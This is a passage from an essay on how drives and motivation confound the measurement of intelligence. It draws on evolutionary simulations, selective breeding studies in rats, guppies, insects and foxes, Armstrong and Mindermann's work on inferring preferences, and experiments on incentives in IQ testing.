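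The effect of foresight also depends on the drive. Foresight gains an animal 4.8 meals a day if it lacks the drive and nothing if it has it. Both animals with the drive open every box, so an observer could not tell which one plans further ahead.

The conflict arises because the drive is crude. An extra reward for opening only marked boxes would also bring the short-sighted animal 4.8 meals, and would not harm the far-sighted one. This works as long as the marks show which boxes hold food. If that changed, an animal with this reward would keep opening marked boxes, while a far-sighted animal without it could stop as soon as it learned of the change.

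The example also suggests why old drives can survive in cleverer animals. Suppose the extra foresight uses 0.3 of a meal a day. The short-sighted animal with the crude drive nets 4 meals. It would net 3.7 if it gained foresight and kept the drive, nothing if it lost the drive without gaining foresight, and 4.5 if it gained foresight and lost the drive. Selection may never produce both changes, because each is harmful on its own. If foresight also helped the animal avoid predators, it might spread anyway, and selection would then start to weaken the drive. Meanwhile, the animals would have foresight but still have the old drive. Yudkowsky thinks something like this happened to humans, who used their new ability to plan to get more of what they already wanted, such as sugar and sex.

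### Evolving motives and learning together

In all these experiments the researchers chose the rewards. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) explains why animals that learn must inherit at least some of theirs. An animal can improve its behaviour by learning only if something in it evaluates the results. It might learn a way of evaluating them, but only by using another, so at least one must be innate.

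In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated agents that learned during their lives, guided by inherited evaluations that evolved across generations. The agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls. Each agent had two small neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The action network chose the agent's moves. The agent inherited this network's starting weights, and learning changed them. The evaluation network judged how good the agent's situation was, and its inherited weights stayed fixed for life. When a move led to a better evaluation, the agent became more likely to make that move again.

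Ackley and Littman compared agents that both learned and evolved with agents that only learned, only evolved, had fixed random weights, or wandered at random. They found that more populations survived to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and report that the original study published no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind, each ending when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

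| Agents | Average steps survived | Populations alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 863.8 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 2.3% |

Combining evolution and learning again gave the best results, but evolution added only about 61 steps, or 6%, to what learning achieved without it. Better motives can't account for all of that gain, because evolution also shaped the action network's starting weights. The 2,000-step limit may hide some of the benefit, since it cut short more trials in the combined condition than in any other. Still, the rebuilt simulation only modestly supports the idea that learners need motives tuned by evolution.

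Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo then replaced the networks with short lists of rules, which learned better. Populations whose rule lists learned but did not evolve survived 1,149 steps on average, longer than populations whose networks did both. Adding evolution to the rule lists extended survival by another 128 steps, about twice the gain it brought to the networks. Better learners may make better use of inherited motives, which would explain the larger gain. But the rule lists replaced the evaluation network as well as the action network, so the change in evaluation could also explain it.

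Ackley and Littman's agents also had an easy evaluation problem. As Batali and Grundy point out, the evaluation network received each agent's health and energy directly, and those two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy's agents had to judge their situation from inputs that were much harder to interpret. In some of their worlds, populations evolved motivation systems accurate enough to improve learning. These systems tended to misrepresent the world in consistent ways, and the distortions often made behaviour more successful. So even when the best motives guide an agent towards success, they need not represent its situation accurately.

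### What small grids leave out

Batali and Grundy warn that it is often unclear how much the details of a grid world affect the results. They tried several kinds of agent in three more abstract worlds, and the results depended strongly on both the agent and the world. In their search for optimal rewards, Sorg and colleagues included curiosity as a possible reward because they expected it to help, so the search only had to find the right amount. The result shows that curiosity can make up for short foresight, but not that evolution would find it among all the drives an animal could have, or that it was the best of them.

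The simulations also don't show which way a particular drive should change in a real animal. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a few studies in which squirrels recovered less than 30% of the nuts they hid, apparently mostly because they forgot where the rest were. Suppose a better memory raised the share recovered from 30% to 60%. The squirrel could then get through the winter with half as many hidden nuts, which would favour a weaker urge to hoard. But each nut it hid would also be twice as likely to feed it, which would favour a stronger urge if food was so short that every extra nut improved its chances of survival.

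## What selective breeding has shown

In a selective breeding experiment, the breeders know which animals they chose and why, whereas nobody can tell from the history of a wild lineage alone which traits selection favoured. Breeders can also give every generation the same food and cages. From the same stock, they can breed one line for high values of a trait and another for low values, then compare the two.

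Breeders choose animals that do well on some test or have large brains, because they can't choose for intelligence itself. If a test score also depends on hunger or fear, choosing the best scorers selects for those as well.

### Rats that made few mistakes in a maze

The psychologist Edward Tolman (1924) tried to breed a "bright" and a "dull" line from 82 white rats, starting each line with nine males and nine females, but his maze scores were unreliable. His student Robert Tryon took over the research and carried out the first major long-term study (Innis, *Tolman and Tryon*, 1992).

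*The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) describes how Tryon began in 1927 with 142 rats of mixed ancestry. Each rat ran 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. Tryon mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other, did the same with the dullest rats from the dullest litters, and continued for 18 generations. According to Hamilton (1935), he also chose breeders for health and fertility. By the seventh generation the scores of the two lines hardly overlapped, and further selection made little difference. Heron (1941), in *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability*, reported on his own bright and dull lines after 16 generations.

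Research on experimenters' expectations later raised a challenge to Tryon's results. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats and told some students that their animals were "maze-bright". These rats did slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a page on Gwern.net, replies that Tryon's differences were far larger and that a machine ran his tests, so nobody handled the rats during them. The reply is convincing. Expectations could still have influenced how people raised the rats, but Tryon standardized that too.

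The lines inherited a difference in maze performance, but it was much narrower than "bright" and "dull" suggest. Hall describes an experiment in which Krechevsky gave 13 bright rats, 14 dull rats and 20 unselected rats a box with no correct path. The bright rats mostly tried rules about position, such as always going left. The dull rats mostly tried rules about what they could see.

If the dull rats attended more to what they saw, they should do better on visual problems. Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, found that they did. The researchers taught descendants of both lines to choose a lit compartment over a dark one, or the reverse, and then switched the rule. The dull rats made fewer errors and learned the new rule faster. The two lines did equally well on a very simple left-or-right problem, perhaps because all the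 rats solved it quickly.

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a recent review, suggests that rats could have solved Tryon's maze without a mental map, by memorising a series of turns or even by following the scent of earlier rats. When Tolman later gave rats from both lines a chance to take a shortcut, about equal numbers from each line took it. Tryon himself advised against calling a maze score "maze ability" in *Individual Differences* (Tryon 1942), because the term implies a general capacity to learn all kinds of mazes.

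### Hunger and fear in the maze

The lines also differed in motivation. Hall mentions a brief report by Tryon that the dull rats were more upset than the bright ones inside the maze, while the bright rats were more upset elsewhere. So the bright rats weren't calmer in general, but Tryon may have bred them to be calm in mazes. He also studied emotional differences in ordinary rats. *Studies in Individual Differences in Maze Ability* (Tryon, Tryon and Kuznets, 1941) reports that rats differ consistently in how much they hide, flee and squeal.

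In 1949 L. V. Searle tested Tryon's bright and dull lines on many other tasks. His results suggested that the lines differed in learning, but also that the bright rats were keener on food and the dull rats were more afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Both differences would have helped the bright line in Tryon's experiment, where rats ran for food through an apparatus with moving parts.

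Selecting rats on a maze score can change their calmness as well as their ability, even if the two traits are not genetically correlated. Suppose that the score is 0.7 times a rat's ability plus 0.3 times its calmness in the maze, that each trait has a genetic variance of 1, and that no gene affects both. A breeder who selects on the score with a gradient of 0.5 then selects on ability with a gradient of 0.35 and, without meaning to, on calmness with a gradient of 0.15. By the breeder's equation, ability rises by 0.35 units a generation and calmness by 0.15. After seven generations, the rats are 2.45 units abler and 1.05 units calmer.

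Crossing the lines could help distinguish this from the effect of shared genes. If the same genes affected ability and calmness, the two would still tend to go together in the grandchildren of a bright-dull cross. If different genes affected them, most of the association would disappear, except where the genes lay close together on a chromosome. Tryon made such a cross and tested 203 of the grandchildren, but Hall reports only their maze errors.

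Reliable maze scores don't separate intelligence from motivation, because rats can differ as consistently in hunger as in intelligence. In a large unselected group, Tryon found that errors on a similar maze had a reliability of 0.99, where 1 means that two comparable sets of trials rank the animals identically. Rats that ran the maze again six to eight months later kept much the same order. Tryon also pointed out that other researchers had found reliable differences among very hungry rats (0.97) and among slightly hungry rats (0.86). These were separate groups, so we can't tell from these figures whether the best rat in the very hungry group would still have been the best when less hungry.

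Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, found that the advantage of a bright line can depend on how the animals grow up. They tested another pair of bright and dull lines, bred at McGill University. In normal cages, the bright rats averaged 117.0 errors and the dull ones 164.0. When both lines grew up in a restricted environment, the averages were 169.7 and 169.5. Cages with plenty of things to explore also removed the difference, but because the dull rats improved to the level of the bright ones. The bright rats gained little or nothing from the richer cages, possibly because the test was too easy to show any gain.

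One explanation is that the bright rats had inherited an inclination to seek out experience rather than a better ability to learn. In an ordinary cage they would learn more than dull rats, but in a nearly empty one there would be nothing to learn. Hayes (1962), in *Genes, Drives, and Intellect*, proposed a theory of this kind, in which people and animals inherit "experience-producing drives" and acquire their intellectual abilities through the resulting experience. On that theory, breeding for intelligence would always mean breeding for motives. Cooper and Zubek's results fit it, but they also fit simpler explanations. For example, growing up in a bare cage might make any rat too frightened of a maze for its ability to matter.

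### Guppies with larger brains

Breeders can select animals by brain size instead of test score, as Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues did with guppies, small tropical fish. Hunger for a reward or fear of a maze can affect a test score but not the weight of a brain, so any change in the selected fish's drives must come from inheritance shared with brain size or from chance.

*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes the selection rule. The researchers began with three separate groups of 75 pairs. They let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. Longer fish have heavier brains, so they calculated how much heavier or lighter each brain was than expected for the fish's length and added the two parents' figures. In the first round they bred from the offspring of pairs in the top and bottom quarters,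 and in later rounds from the offspring of the 30 pairs with the highest totals and the 30 with the lowest. This produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

Relative brain size responded quickly to selection. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference after two generations. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports that the difference had reached 15.4% by the fifth generation, and that the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

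Large-brained females did better on a test that required learning to use number as a cue. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defend this result against Healy and Rowe, who doubted it showed that larger brains are better at learning. Males are hard to motivate with food, so a later experiment offered them a female at the end of a maze. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, found that the large-brained males learned the route faster.

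The advantage did not extend to every test. In serial reversal learning, an animal learns which of two signs marks the reward, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches which sign is correct. Among 96 females of the seventh generation, brain size did not predict how the fish approached this task. Kotrschal's team had thus changed performance on some tasks, which is weaker evidence of greater intelligence than improvement on every task would be.

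The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The obvious explanation is that a larger brain uses more energy. But *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that large-brained males had more of the traits that help males mate. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, large-brained females lived longer among predators, while brain size made no difference to male survival.

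Selection for larger brains also changed the fish's temperament. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that large-brained fish had a more "proactive" personality, biologists' term for animals that are bold, active and not easily stressed. They explored an unfamiliar tank more, settled down in it sooner, and released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined. They were also slower to start feeding from a new food source.

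This complicates the learning results, because a fish that settles down sooner has more time to learn in any test that starts with a move to a strange tank. In the male maze, males with more developed sexual traits may also be keener to reach a female. Better learning could still be the main reason for the large-brained fish's scores, but drives can still affect the test even though the fish were selected only on brain weight.

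These side effects are less likely to be accidents because there are three lines in each direction. Any two small populations drift apart by chance, so with one bright line and one dull line, as in Tryon's experiment, a difference in an unselected trait could easily be an accident. With three pairs, chance alone would put the large-brained line ahead in all three only one time in eight. That chance is not negligible when researchers measure many traits, so the size of a difference matters as well as its consistency.

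### Flies, worms and wasps that learn quickly

Insects breed fast enough for much longer experiments. In a study reported in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay their eggs on either of two kinds of fruit jelly, one containing bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the same jellies without quinine. Flies that still avoided the jelly that had been bitter left more descendants. The experiment ran for 51 generations, and by about the fifteenth the flies were clearly better at avoiding that jelly. Mery and Kawecki attributed this to faster learning and better memory. Their selection rule could also have favoured flies that disliked quinine more, since a stronger dislike gives a fly more reason to remember.

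A 2003 study reported that when food was short, fly larvae from lines selected for learning competed less well than larvae from unselected lines. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, reviews this and similar experiments. Flies selected for learning also had shorter lives, and flies selected for long-term memory coped less well with drying out. Male worms selected for learning about smells were less active and died sooner, but they fathered more offspring.

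*Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* notes that larvae also became worse competitors in flies selected for fast development and for resistance to disease or parasites. The decline is therefore not specific to selection for learning, and several kinds of strong selection may lead to it. It is also unclear why the larvae of flies selected for learning competed worse. They may have eaten more slowly, which would be a change in drive, or turned food into growth less efficiently, which would not.

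A newer experiment found almost no disadvantage to fast learning. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on other insects, from lines selected for fast learning with wasps from unselected lines. The two groups had similar lifespans, fat reserves, body size, egg numbers and kinds of memory. However, when the researchers stopped selecting, the fast-learning lines gradually returned to the old learning rate, and they did so sooner than lines where selection had only been weakened. This suggests that fast learning has some small disadvantage that none of these measures detected.

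### Breeding for temperament

Breeders have also selected animals for a drive and then tested what they can learn. Hall selected rats for fear, which he measured by putting each rat in a brightly lit enclosure for two minutes on each of 12 days and counting the days on which it urinated or defecated. The original 145 rats averaged 3.86 days. After 12 generations, the fearful line averaged 10.40 days and the fearless line 1.65. The lines also differed in aggression, although Hall had not selected for it. In a test of fighting, 15 fearless males started 326 attacks and 15 fearful males started 68.

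Selection for fear can greatly change a learning score. *Avoidance learning and failure to learn in two strains of rats* tested two lines that differed in emotionality. For three days, most warning signals were followed by electric shocks that the rats could do nothing about. Then the researchers opened a gate so that a rat could avoid the shock by going through in time. Rats from the calm line did so on 69.8% of the trials, compared with 21.2% for the fearful line. Someone who saw only these figures might call the calm line much more intelligent.

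The best-known selection for temperament is the Russian silver fox experiment, which Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* describes a starting population of 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Only foxes that reacted to people in a friendly way, by whining or wagging their tails, could breed, which was about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation. Within several generations, most foxes sought human contact. *Human Social Evolution* lists other changes, including floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts, a less active stress system and a longer mating season.

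In 2005 Brian Hare and his colleagues tested whether the foxes had also become better at understanding people. They hid food and pointed to it. Fox cubs from the tame line followed such gestures as well as puppies did, and better than cubs from a line not bred for tameness. No one had selected the foxes for this skill, so Hare's team concluded that it was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression.

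If breeding foxes for tameness made them better able to read human gestures, then selection on motivation changed an ability. But a cub that isn't afraid of people may look at a pointing hand for longer and have more attention to spare for the food. The untamed foxes could have had the same ability and been too wary to use it. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that some dolphins and seals also seem to understand human signals, usually after years of close contact with people, so domestication isn't necessary for the skill. In goats, *Domestication and breeding objective did not shape the interpretation* found no sign that domestication had changed how well the animals used social or physical cues.

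Whether the experiment began with wild foxes is also in dispute. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that it did not. *Fear and Foxes* explains that the founders had ancestors on farms in Prince Edward Island, Canada, where breeders valued foxes that had beautiful fur and would reproduce in captivity. *Human Social Evolution* puts this earlier captivity at about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* at more than 50 generations, with selection for docility. Some of the features people credit to Belyaev's selection may therefore be older than his experiment. The "domestication syndrome", the set of bodily changes that supposedly comes with tameness, is also in doubt. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* argues that the shared changes occur because domestication disrupts reproduction.

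These objections weaken the claim that selecting for tameness turns a wild fox into something like a dog within a few generations. They weaken Hare's result much less, because it depends on comparing two lines of farmed foxes, only one of them bred for tameness.

Selection on one drive can leave others unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment in which researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for low fear of humans. The birds became calmer, more tolerant of each other and less inclined to explore, but they wanted to perch and bathe in dust as much as before.

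### Whether any line changed in ability alone

Most of these experiments produced side effects, but not all in the same direction. Large-brained guppies explored more, while worms that learned well were less active. Tryon's bright rats were calmer than the dull ones in one place and more upset in another. So we can't predict from these experiments whether a more intelligent line will be bolder or hungrier, for example.

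None of these experiments clearly shows a line's ability changing while its motivation stayed the same. The wasps come closest, but the measures that showed no difference were mostly of their bodies, lifespans and reproduction, and none assessed how eagerly they searched for a reward. A finding of no side effects covers only the traits that researchers measured, and they often don't measure drives.

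Kotrschal's team tested whether large-brained guppies were more inclined to feed, since their bigger brains and smaller guts might have made them hungrier, and found no difference. That removes hunger as an explanation of the females' better learning, but not boldness. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, crossed twelve inbred lines of fruit flies in every combination. They measured how well the offspring learned about smells and which smells they preferred without training, and found no evidence of a genetic correlation between the two. If that is right, selection could improve the flies' learning without altering those preferences. But a moderate correlation would be easy to miss with only twelve lines.

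Timgren (1975) got the opposite kind of result with rats from lines selected for how readily they learned to avoid shocks. The line that learned faster also responded more strongly to going without food. Shock and hunger seem to have little to do with each other, so a breeder who checked only the rats' reaction to shock would have missed the difference in their response to hunger.

Changing the incentive is a better check. Markowitz and Becker ran their visual task with shock for 25 rats and with food for 24 others, and Tryon's "dull" line did better both times. Neither a difference in hunger nor one in sensitivity to shock can explain both results. Most likely, the "dull" rats were better at visual problems, or at least more attentive to what they saw.

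A breeder could build the same check into the selection rule by averaging scores from four tests with different rewards, each depending on a different drive. In the earlier calculation, one drive accounted for 0.3 of the maze score and rose by 0.15 a generation. With the same selection on the average score, ability still rises by 0.35 a generation, but each drive rises by only 0.0375. This works only for drives that differ from test to test. If all four tests frighten the animals in the same way, calmness still accounts for 0.3 of the average and still rises by 0.15.

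## Telling ability from willingness

Changing the reward, as Markowitz and Becker did when they tested rats with both food and shock, helps a researcher who already suspects which drives affect the scores. Otherwise, a low score from a rat, a schoolchild or an AI model may reflect a lack of ability or a lack of motivation. There is a mathematical argument that no amount of observation can show which is lacking unless we also assume something about how ability and motivation produce behaviour.

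### Many explanations of the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines computer programs that try to infer what people want from what they do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. Most such programs assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and these programs treat a mistake that someone repeats many times as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann asked how much anyone could infer about what people want without assuming anything about how well they reason.

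Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by giving every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, p, contains all the agent's skill and biases. It turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation, so p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer only has to split the policy back into a planner and a reward function.

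Suppose that a rat passes four junctions. Food lies to the left at the first two and to the right at the last two. The rat always goes left, left, right, left. At least four explanations fit:

- It wants the food and makes one mistake.
- It wants to avoid the food and is so bad at this that it succeeds only at the last junction.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- It wants to make exactly those four turns, for their own sake, and does so perfectly.

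All four predict the same turns forever. The problem is general, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour. An explanation with the opposite motive is just as easy to construct. If planner p produces the behaviour when given reward R, then a second planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative produces the same behaviour when given −R, because the two minus signs cancel. If the person wanted R, a program that tried to help them by serving −R would do the reverse of what they wanted.

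Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a thing, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 10,000 bits long. No explanation can be much shorter, because any program that describes a planner and a reward also yields the policy if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. The fixed routine comes very close to that minimum, because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. So does the agent that wants exactly what it does. The explanation that most people would call correct must also specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. If that takes another 500 bits, the fixed routine is simpler by nearly 500 bits.

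Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, between cultures and sometimes within one conversation, so choosing a sensible explanation seems to add information that isn't in the behaviour.

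Simplicity might still help a little against the opposite motive. The proof shows only that the two explanations differ in length by at most a modest constant. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as it halved the weight of Legg and Hutter's environments, a ten-bit difference means odds of about a thousand to one. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language, and nobody has a principled way to choose the language. Penalising explanations that take long to compute doesn't rule out the fixed routine either, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself.

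### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, writes that people tend to misread the result, either as irrelevant or as proof that we can't know anything. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions. One of these, "People are at least weakly rational", rules out the rat that wants to avoid food but nearly always finds it.

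The real disagreement is over how much we need to assume. In Armstrong's hopeful case, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for a program to understand psychology papers and novels, which contain far more information about what people want. In the gloomy case, preferences and biases overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste. The program would then treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behavior. Making it more intelligent would not help, because it would lack a definition of the difference between preferences and biases, which no amount of reasoning can supply.

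Further evidence can make a second explanation of the same action reasonable. Suppose Alice has a full house in a poker game, and only one possible hand would beat it. If Bob's two cards were random, the chance that he held that hand would be 1 in 990, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but she reasons well in both cases because her beliefs about his cards also differ.

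We could watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. She will call when she is sure to win if she wants money, and when she is sure to lose if she wants Bob to win. This works only if we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows. We could also look at how she decides. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner, but we would have to be sure that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represented that chance. This is hard to establish for a human brain. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who smokes but disapproves of smoking gives us two pieces of evidence about the same wishes, and bias may explain the difference between them.

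Experiments are much more informative if we assume the agent is competent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that always behaves optimally. Many rewards fit its behaviour in a single environment, but an experimenter who can choose the environments can eliminate most of that ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity is superficial, such as whether all the rewards are twice as large. Similarly, we could use easier ground to distinguish a fixed habit from a target catch in the foraging bird because we considered only two kinds of bird. The assumption need not be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

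One could also assume that people reason about as well as their brains allow in the kind of environment their ancestors lived in. Many apparent biases might then be sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely difficult to carry out, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly are not. They seem right about goals, but a weaker version of the assumption might still hold, because an animal whose planning generally thwarted its own drives would have left few descendants, whatever those drives were for.

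Psychologists who study animals withhold food for a day and assume that this changes what a rat wants but not how well it thinks. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, hunger is another feature of the situation, and a fixed routine could include "when hungry, turn left". Experimenters reject that description because of what biologists know about hunger, since a preference for simpler explanations could not rule it out.

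### Hungry fish and persistent pheasants

In the 1960s, the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared learning in fish, rats and other animals, and had to account for differences in hunger. Nobody knows how long a fish must go without food to be as hungry as a rat that hasn't eaten for a day, or how large a fish's reward must be to matter as much as a rat's. Bitterman proposed varying hunger and reward widely within each species, rather than trying to make the species equally hungry, and checking whether the difference in learning between species ever disappeared. He called this control by systematic variation.

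The invented figures below show the percentage of correct choices made by rats and by two kinds of fish.

| Hours without food | Rats | Fish A | Fish B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| 24 | 85 | 65 | 60 |
| 48 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| 96 | 65 | 85 | 60 |

When Fish A is hungry enough, it scores as high as the rats at their best, so its low score after 24 hours without food came from a lack of appetite. Fish B never scores above 65, however hungry it is, so a lack of appetite can't explain its low scores. A researcher who tested every animal only after 24 hours would miss this difference and conclude that both fish learn worse than rats.

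Bitterman tested rats and fish on serial reversal learning, a task on which large-brained and small-brained guppies later showed no difference. In his early experiments, rats learned each new reversal faster than the last, and fish did not. His laboratory later found conditions under which goldfish improved too. Systematic variation rules out only the variables that the experimenter thinks to vary, and Bitterman had evidently missed one in the early experiments.

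In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed the experiments and argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates. Wherever one species did worse than another, the cause could be what it perceived, how it moved or how much it wanted the reward. He proposed treating all these species as equally intelligent until someone showed otherwise.

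Macphail was right that most of the comparisons were confounded, but his default assumption that species are equally intelligent is harder to accept. A confounded comparison does not show whether two species differ in intelligence, and equality is no more likely than any other starting point. The assumption is also nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always suggest another drive or sense that the experimenter failed to control.

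Comparing individuals of one species avoids differences in senses and limbs, but not in motivation. *Genes, evolution and intelligence* (Bouchard, 2014) argues that many species have a general factor of intelligence, meaning that animals that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that this factor is heritable and related to brain size. Hunger could produce the same correlations between tests. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each of six tests comes from how much an animal wants food, and the rest from a different, unrelated skill for each test. Every pair of tests will then have a correlation of 0.25, and a statistician will find a general factor even though there is no general ability. If hunger were the cause, using food as the reward in some tests and escape or company in others would weaken the correlations.

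In 2016, Jayden van Horik and Joah Madden described an experiment in which they gave young pheasants unfamiliar puzzles that held food, a common way of measuring animal intelligence. The birds' motivational traits predicted which of them would succeed, but their performance on learning tests did not. A researcher who had used only the puzzles would therefore have mistaken eager birds for clever ones. Persistence at the puzzle would be weak evidence of motivation, because a bird that is making progress has more reason to continue. A better measure is one that the bird's skill can't affect, such as how soon it takes food lying in the open.

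### Paying people to try harder

People who take an IQ test may differ in how much they care as well as in ability. Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, combined earlier experiments in which researchers had offered some test-takers a reward. Across 46 samples with 2,008 people, incentives raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.89), as quoted in *What Is IQ*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It. This is nearly 10 points on an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points. According to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011), the gain was about four points for people who started above average and almost 15 for those who started below.

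In a second study, observers watched videos of adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard they were trying. The boys who seemed more motivated scored higher. Duckworth and colleagues argued that IQ scores predict success later in life partly because they measure motivation, which also helps at school and work. But a boy who finds the questions too hard may slump and look away, and an observer would then mistake his low ability for low motivation.

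The estimate of 10 points has not held up. Some of the data came from Stephen Breuning, a psychologist later convicted of scientific fraud. Warne (2025), in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, published on the website of a company that sells IQ tests, lists the 2011 paper as retracted. According to a passage quoted in *Is trying harder enough?*, the estimate is no longer statistically significant after correction for publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. The samples were also narrow, as only two of the 46 consisted of adults, which Gignac (2018) points out in *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*.

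Gignac tested 99 adult volunteers twice, once with a payment for good performance and once without, and varied which came first. With the payment, people reported trying harder, but their scores didn't change significantly. He suggests that money may improve adults' scores only on simple tests of speed. That is plausible, because people can choose to work faster but can't solve a hard puzzle just by choosing to.

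Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac followed this up in 2022 with larger samples. Among 3,007 people, reported effort correlated with scores at about 0.28. They then randomly assigned payments in three experiments with 1,201 people in total. None of the experiments found a significant effect, and larger payments did no more than smaller ones. The combined effect was 0.166 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points, a quarter of the earlier estimate. Bates and Gignac concluded that effort and scores correlate partly because able people expect to do well and therefore report more effort.

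But these experiments measured the effect of payment, not of effort. If the payment raised effort by one standard deviation, then a standard deviation of effort raises scores by 2.5 points. If it raised effort by only a quarter of that, the same result would mean that a standard deviation of effort raises scores by about 10 points. Researchers can estimate the effect of effort by measuring how much the payment changes both scores and effort, then dividing the change in scores by the change in effort. Statisticians call this using the payment as an instrument. It works only if payment affects scores through effort alone. If money also makes people nervous, for example, it isn't an intervention on effort in the sense introduced earlier.

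Bates's later paper, *Is trying harder enough?*, uses this method. PsyPost's *Trying harder on an intelligence test does not actually improve your score* (2026) reports that payment increased people's effort but did not change their performance on spatial reasoning questions, so the estimated effect of effort was close to zero. An experiment with more than 1,200 adults, which used a different effort questionnaire and a paper-folding test, had the same result.

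This last experiment measured effort by how hard people said they planned to try. People who have just heard about a bonus may say they will try harder and then do what they would have done anyway. Benjamin Enke and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by timing people on simple decision problems that often mislead them. Higher incentives made people take longer, so they did try harder, but they made almost as many mistakes.

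Willingness probably makes little difference to an ordinary reasoning score among adults who have volunteered for a study, because they are already willing to try. A teenager who fills in answers at random to get out of the room would surely do better if he tried, but experiments on volunteers can't show how common such teenagers are.

### Personality and ability

Even if effort during the test has little effect on scores, clever people might still tend to want different things from other people. A 2023 meta-analysis by Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones covered 60,690 relations between 79 personality traits and 97 cognitive abilities, with data from millions of people. Psychologists had long known that ability is correlated with openness (enjoyment of ideas, art and new experiences). Stanek and Ones also found considerable links with parts of other traits, including neuroticism (a tendency to worry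 and low moods), extraversion and conscientiousness.

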